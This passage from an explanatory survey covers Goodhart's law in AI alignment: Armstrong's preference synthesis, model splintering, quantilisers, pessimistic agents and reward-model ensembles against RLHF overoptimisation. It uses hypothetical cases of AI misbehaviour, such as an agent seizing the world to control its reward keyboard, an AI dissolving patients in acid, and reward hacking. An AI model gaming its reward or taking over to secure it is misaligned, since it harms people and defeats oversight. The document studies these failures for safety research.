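- It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged, for instance, might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
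- It puts the groups on a common scale, weights them by strength, and adds them together. Direct contradictions are rare, so Armstrong expected compromises to emerge from the sum.
- It adjusts the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong attachment to a particular person.

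Armstrong considered preferences about one's own identity more fragile than other preferences, so by default the AI combines them using something like the soft minimum he had suggested in 2018, to keep any of them from falling too low. The AI also gives less weight to opinions about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may not apply, and it may count ambiguous extremes as slightly bad. This is a modest precaution against extremal Goodhart.

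The procedure is meant to produce an adequate utility function, not an ideal one. If the person is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will reflect that, although the AI removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes.

Armstrong discusses Goodhart's law only briefly in the agenda. He cites his argument that no Goodhart problem remains if the AI accounts properly for uncertainty and fuzziness, and acknowledges that others dispute this. He also gives a reason to expect that a rough approximation would be safe. For example, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that this violates their preferences, so a highly intelligent AI should see it too. A commenter objected that the synthesis procedure seemed to be separate from the AI, so the AI's intelligence couldn't correct the procedure's errors. Armstrong answered that the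 designers would give the AI the ideal definition and have it work out the best approximation, so his argument assumes that the definition is right.

Armstrong used the same definition to answer Demski on realisability. Under it, the AI is uncertain only about facts, such as how someone would answer a hypothetical question, and the difficulty becomes whether the procedure captures what people care about. Another commenter observed that once designers have chosen a procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising preferences instead of learning them.

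In July 2019 Charlie Steiner, a researcher sympathetic to Armstrong's agenda, published the most detailed criticism of it in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He thought the agenda relied too much on hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition had spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power outperformed those features, and he expected something similar here. He compared the agenda to a dam blueprint drawn by someone who knows little about steel and water.

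Steiner also suspected that the hardest steps were ones the agenda treats briefly. To extract a partial preference, an AI must already be able to attribute beliefs and desires to a person the way other people do. Meta-preferences worried him more, since people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. When a commenter asked how an AI could extend a preference for "positive conscious experiences" to every possible physical system, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

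A commenter on Steiner's post proposed a simpler method, in which an AI could find every reasonable way of generalising from what people have told it, construct cases where these generalisations disagree, and ask people about those cases. Steiner doubted that people's answers about a distant future would be reliable. Armstrong's later experiments used a similar method on a much smaller problem.

### When concepts come apart

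In the agenda, Armstrong had already discussed preferences whose terms stop making sense in new conditions. People who prefer "natural" products, for instance, usually want them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, but new technology could produce things with only some of these qualities. In 2020 he named the general problem "model splintering", which happens when an AI moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and its old concepts no longer fit.

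Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate this with an AI police officer that learned an old definition of death as the heart stopping, and so would arrest heart transplant surgeons. For most of history a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, so any of them could serve as the definition. Medicine then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two following. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where such features no longer occur together, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The paper lists Goodhart's law among the problems this could help with, since a proxy fails when it stops occurring together with the features it used to accompany.

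This was a change of emphasis for Armstrong. In 2018 and 2019 he had the AI average over a set of candidate goals that included the true one. In 2020 he argued against approximating an ideal theory that covers every possible universe. Researchers can usually describe a breakdown in Bayesian terms afterwards, but he thought the real difficulty was handling a feature nobody had included. This is close to Demski's objection, although Armstrong did not present it as a concession.

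In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested the approach with ACE, an algorithm developed by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent avoids lava and monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test the coin can be anywhere, and the agent receives no reward signal.

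The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels, compared them with its training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. One version, the "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two. For another, a person looked at one image for each goal and chose the correct goal, which the agent then used as its reward while training on the new levels. The team tested the standard agent and the final ACE agent on 50,000 levels each.

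| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than random movement, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The prudent agent is a small working example of Armstrong's original proposal, and it beat the standard agent without any new information about the goal. The conditions were favourable, since the correct goal was one of only two candidates and an agent can often collect the coin while moving right. The human choice added another six percentage points, which fits Shah's point about learning. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

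Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many example levels, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero. The latest published version of the work is from September 2025. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address neural networks more generally, when a misleading feature accompanies the right one in every training example, as the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. Since the training data can't show which feature matters, they propose learning a set of concepts instead of only one.

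## How cautious an AI should be with its proxy

Armstrong wanted an AI's caution to come from what it knows about people's goals. Many other researchers have proposed adding caution separately, by limiting how hard the AI pursues its proxy. They hope that a moderate increase in V will still raise U, even if the largest possible increase would not.

### Satisficers, quantilisers and pessimism

A satisficer stops once its proxy score is good enough. For instance, a satisficing diner might book the first restaurant they find rated at least 6. A low-impact AI avoids plans that would change the world or other agents' power beyond some limit. A commenter on Armstrong's April 2020 post, *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, pointed out that the plan with the least impact might be to kill everyone and then shut down, because living people would keep changing the world.

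The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which Garrabrant mentioned as a remedy for extremal Goodhart. It uses a relative limit instead, picking at random from the top fraction q of policies. Suppose there are a million policies and ten of them are disastrous. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks one of the best 10,000, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, even if all ten disastrous policies score highly. A maximiser would certainly choose a disastrous policy if it had the top score. The quantiliser's guarantee holds even if the true goal isn't among the AI's candidates, as long as disastrous policies are rare.

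In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that assumes the worst. The agent has many world-models that predict its observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For example, if four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first three. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

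Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a person, choose its next action. To decide whether to defer, it randomly picks a world-model and a guess about the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their probabilities. The mentor chooses if it would get more reward in that world-model than the agent's worst-case estimate plus a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. They also proved that if designers can put an upper bound on how complex an event is to compute, and the event has never happened before, they can choose the models and β so that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. The event could be the death of everyone, and the designers don't have to define it. The proofs assume that the true world-model is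 in the agent's set, which is the realisability assumption again, and the full calculation is far too large to run.

Cohen gave an informal example in a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. An agent in Oxford might be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or only on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If it believed the second hypothesis, it might take over the world to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still takes the first hypothesis seriously expects little reward from a takeover, because its operators would be unhappy. Cohen admitted that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe.

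### Where to set the limit

Armstrong objected that designers have no guidance on how to choose q or the degree of pessimism. A quantiliser becomes a V-maximiser as q approaches 0 and acts at random at q = 1. An agent with no pessimism also maximises V, and one with complete pessimism is totally conservative. Some setting in between is probably better than either extreme, but where it lies depends on U.

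Armstrong drew two possible curves for how much true value the AI achieves at each q. In one, the value drops sharply if q is too low. In the other, the AI achieves little until q is below that point, and lowering q further does no harm. No single q suits both cases, and designers who can't define U don't know which curve applies. Inaction isn't always safe either. If an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, the right choice depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

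In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found a rule for stopping optimization before it starts to lower the true reward, which works if designers know roughly how wrong the proxy is. They worked with small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They described each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of all policies a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward function increases steadily in one direction through this shape, so the angle between two directions measures how much two reward functions differ.

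An agent that starts inside the shape first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the team's runs.

Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. A step at an angle φ from the proxy can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90°. The proxy score gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the agent should stop when

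proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction

The agent stops when its rate of gain falls below half the maximum if θ is 30°, or below 87% if θ is 60°. The rule prevented the fall in every run, but the agent gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as one without the rule.

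The angle is easier to interpret than q. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data used to build the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward. Designers still need to know something about U to set the angle, as Armstrong would expect.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy stops helping. They rely on mathematical results about how often extreme values occur. If extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the true goal, a very high proxy score usually indicates a very good outcome, and optimisation continues to help. If extreme errors are more common, they account for most of the highest scores, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Nobody can measure which case applies, because nobody can write down the true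 goal.

The results cover only particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues still consider the harmful case a plausible default, because a proxy for complex human preferences can go wrong in so many ways. They want to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. They don't explain how to choose the margin. If the point where more optimisation becomes harmful is unknown, Armstrong's objection applies to the margin too.

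### Scalpel, laser or acid

Armstrong had proposed a different kind of limit in February 2020, in the third part of *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, a series written from the viewpoint of an AI that means well but doesn't know exactly what people want. The AI's task is to cure cancer. It has seen surgeons cut out tumours and received a score for each operation, based roughly on how many cancerous cells remained. It can now cut out tumours with a scalpel, remove them more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

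If it imitates the surgeons, it will use a scalpel and do little better than the best of them. The laser and the acid both score higher, and both are unlike anything in the training data. To tell them apart, the AI looks at what else happened to patients whose operations scored well:

- They survived the operation and lived for years afterwards.
- They thanked the surgeon.
- They paid more tax and were more likely to develop dementia, because they lived longer.
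- They complained more about pain, because patients whose operations had failed had other things to complain about.

Armstrong called these features a "web of connotations" around successful surgery. The AI raises the score while keeping the features about as common as they were after good operations, which rules out acid and allows the laser.

The AI can't yet tell which features people want, so it preserves the bad ones too. It makes sure patients suffer some pain, leaves their risk of dementia alone, and reminds them to thank the surgeon and file their tax returns. If it has to preserve the features too strictly, it goes back to operating with a scalpel.

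People can then relax the limit by telling the AI which features it may change. They might describe an even better operation that is cheap and painless and lets the patient go home quickly. The AI can pursue these improvements until they start to lose their correlation with the other features of a good life. For example, it would reduce pain but stop before it kept patients drugged and blindly happy. Armstrong also wanted it to start with small changes, ask for feedback, and allow for its own ability to make a bad plan sound attractive.

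Armstrong thought this method would be easier to calibrate than a quantiliser because people can comment on features of outcomes but have little basis for choosing q. Designers still have to decide how strictly the AI should preserve the features at first. The method also depends on what the follow-up data include. The AI rejects acid because somebody recorded whether patients survived, but a new treatment could do harm that nobody thought to record.

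### The average against the worst case

In July 2021, Armstrong compared averaging with worst-case reasoning in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He assumed the AI knows every variable that might matter, but not which ones do, and sorted the variables into three groups. Valuable variables, x, are worth more the higher they are. Necessary variables, y, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to stay above zero for anything else to count. Dangerous variables, z, such as suffering, are disastrous if they become very negative.

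One candidate for the true goal is

(x₁ + x₂ + …) × H(y₁) × H(y₂) × … − (e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) + …)

Here H(y) is 1 if y is above zero and 0 otherwise, so if even one necessary variable fails, the valuable ones add nothing. The penalty in the last part grows very fast as a dangerous variable z falls, from 1 point at z = 0 to about 148 at z = −5 and about 22,000 at z = −10.

In each group, n of the N possible variables really matter. There is one candidate for every way of choosing them. The average objective A is the mean score across all the candidates, and the worst-case objective M is the lowest score that any of them gives. If there are 100 possible variables in each group and 10 of them matter, the two objectives respond as follows:

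| Change, with everything else in order | Average A | Worst case M |
|---|---|---|
| One valuable variable rises by 1 | Gains 0.1 | Gains nothing, unless the variable is among the 10 lowest |
| One possibly necessary variable falls below zero | Loses 10% of the value from x | Loses all the value from x |
| One dangerous variable falls from 0 to −5 | Loses about 15 | Loses about 147 |

The second row shows the main difference. When one possibly necessary variable fails, a fraction n/N of the candidates lose their value from x, so A keeps 1 − n/N of that value. The post has some slips here. Its formula multiplies over the dangerous variables instead of the necessary ones, it says the loss happens when the variable rises above zero, and it later uses the n and N of the dangerous variables.

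An AI that maximises A will let one possibly necessary variable fail if this raises the valuable variables by more than about 11%. It becomes more careful as the failures add up, since 20 of them would leave less than 10% of the value. An AI that maximises M won't accept any failure, because it acts as if all 100 variables were necessary. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of 10²⁴ possible variables is necessary. If any of them has already failed, the valuable variables no longer affect M, so the AI would give up almost everything of value for a tiny chance of restoring the failed one.

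Armstrong therefore preferred A, but admitted the comparison was a bit unfair, since he had built A with care and made M by simply taking a minimum. His broader claim was that people can use any good reason for choosing M to improve A instead. If they can say what problem the minimum avoids, they can also estimate how bad the problem is and how much they should give up to avoid it. He called this argument "not fully proven" and conceded that M might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to account for all their preferences.

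A commenter thought the argument might fail against an adversary. Suppose an opponent places landmines along a vehicle's possible routes, and the driver knows how many there are but can't predict where they will be. The opponent will choose the worst placement for the driver, so the driver has to work out what that is and then pick a route at random in suitable proportions. This looks more like M than A. It also resembles Demski's point that maximising an average involves no randomisation.

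Armstrong expected errors in n to do little harm, because they only change A by a constant factor. But they can do more harm for necessary variables. If people think one variable in 100 is necessary when ten are, the AI will let one fail for a gain of just over 1%, and so accept a 10% chance of losing everything. Armstrong acknowledged that putting a variable in the wrong group or leaving it out causes a Goodhart effect. For example, an AI whose goal includes only world GDP and human survival will not protect human happiness, however it combines the two. This problem affects both A and M, and it was his reason for working on model splintering.

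### Tests on learned reward models

Researchers have compared averages and minimums in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and overoptimisation occurs when its scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

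One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. Using the mean score corresponds to A, and using the lowest corresponds to M. This only partly tests Armstrong's argument, because the ensemble's members are separately trained guesses and designers haven't added what they know about the structure of human values.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explained why averaging the reward models' scores gives limited protection. If four models correctly give a bad answer 1 point and a fifth gives it 11, the mean is 3 and the minimum is 1. Using the minimum works as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the answer. They also considered a compromise that subtracts a penalty from the mean when the models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that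 ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members had differed since the first stage of training.

More recent experiments have found little difference between the two rules. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole training process four times, collecting new comparisons in each round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and provided the "true" score. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it learned from had 70 or 160 million. The team trained most versions eight times from different random starting points.

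With the smaller reward models, averaging the models' scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone, and the other ways of combining models performed similarly. With the larger models, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially. By the fourth round they came close to the most reliable method, training a single reward model on the comparisons from every round. Some overoptimisation remained with every method the team tried. More evidence about the goal therefore helped at least as much as combining scores cautiously.

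Theoretical work has continued on both worst-case and averaging methods. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward across an ensemble and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Armstrong had anticipated that someone might prove guarantees for worst-case methods, and thought people could use those guarantees to design a better average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. Either averaging over this distribution or guarding against unfavourable versions of it yields an adjusted reward that standard training can use. This fits Armstrong's view that the two approaches can converge, though it doesn't prove his general claim.

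*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared the rules on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and five AI judges scored them. Only 44 of the questions had a correct answer among the 32. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave 12 correct answers, and picking the one with the highest minimum score gave 13. The best single judge, chosen in advance on other questions, gave 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule is better than the mean. Across all the judges, however, using five instead of one raised the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points and greatly reduced how much the scores overstated quality.

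An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Five judges with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6σ², and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.5σ². In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

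They also proved that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers two points too many, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were two points better. The judges agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect, and both the mean and the minimum are two points too high. Detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab designed a check that uses two outside measures of quality, but it was too imprecise with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimated that a useful result would take about 100,000.
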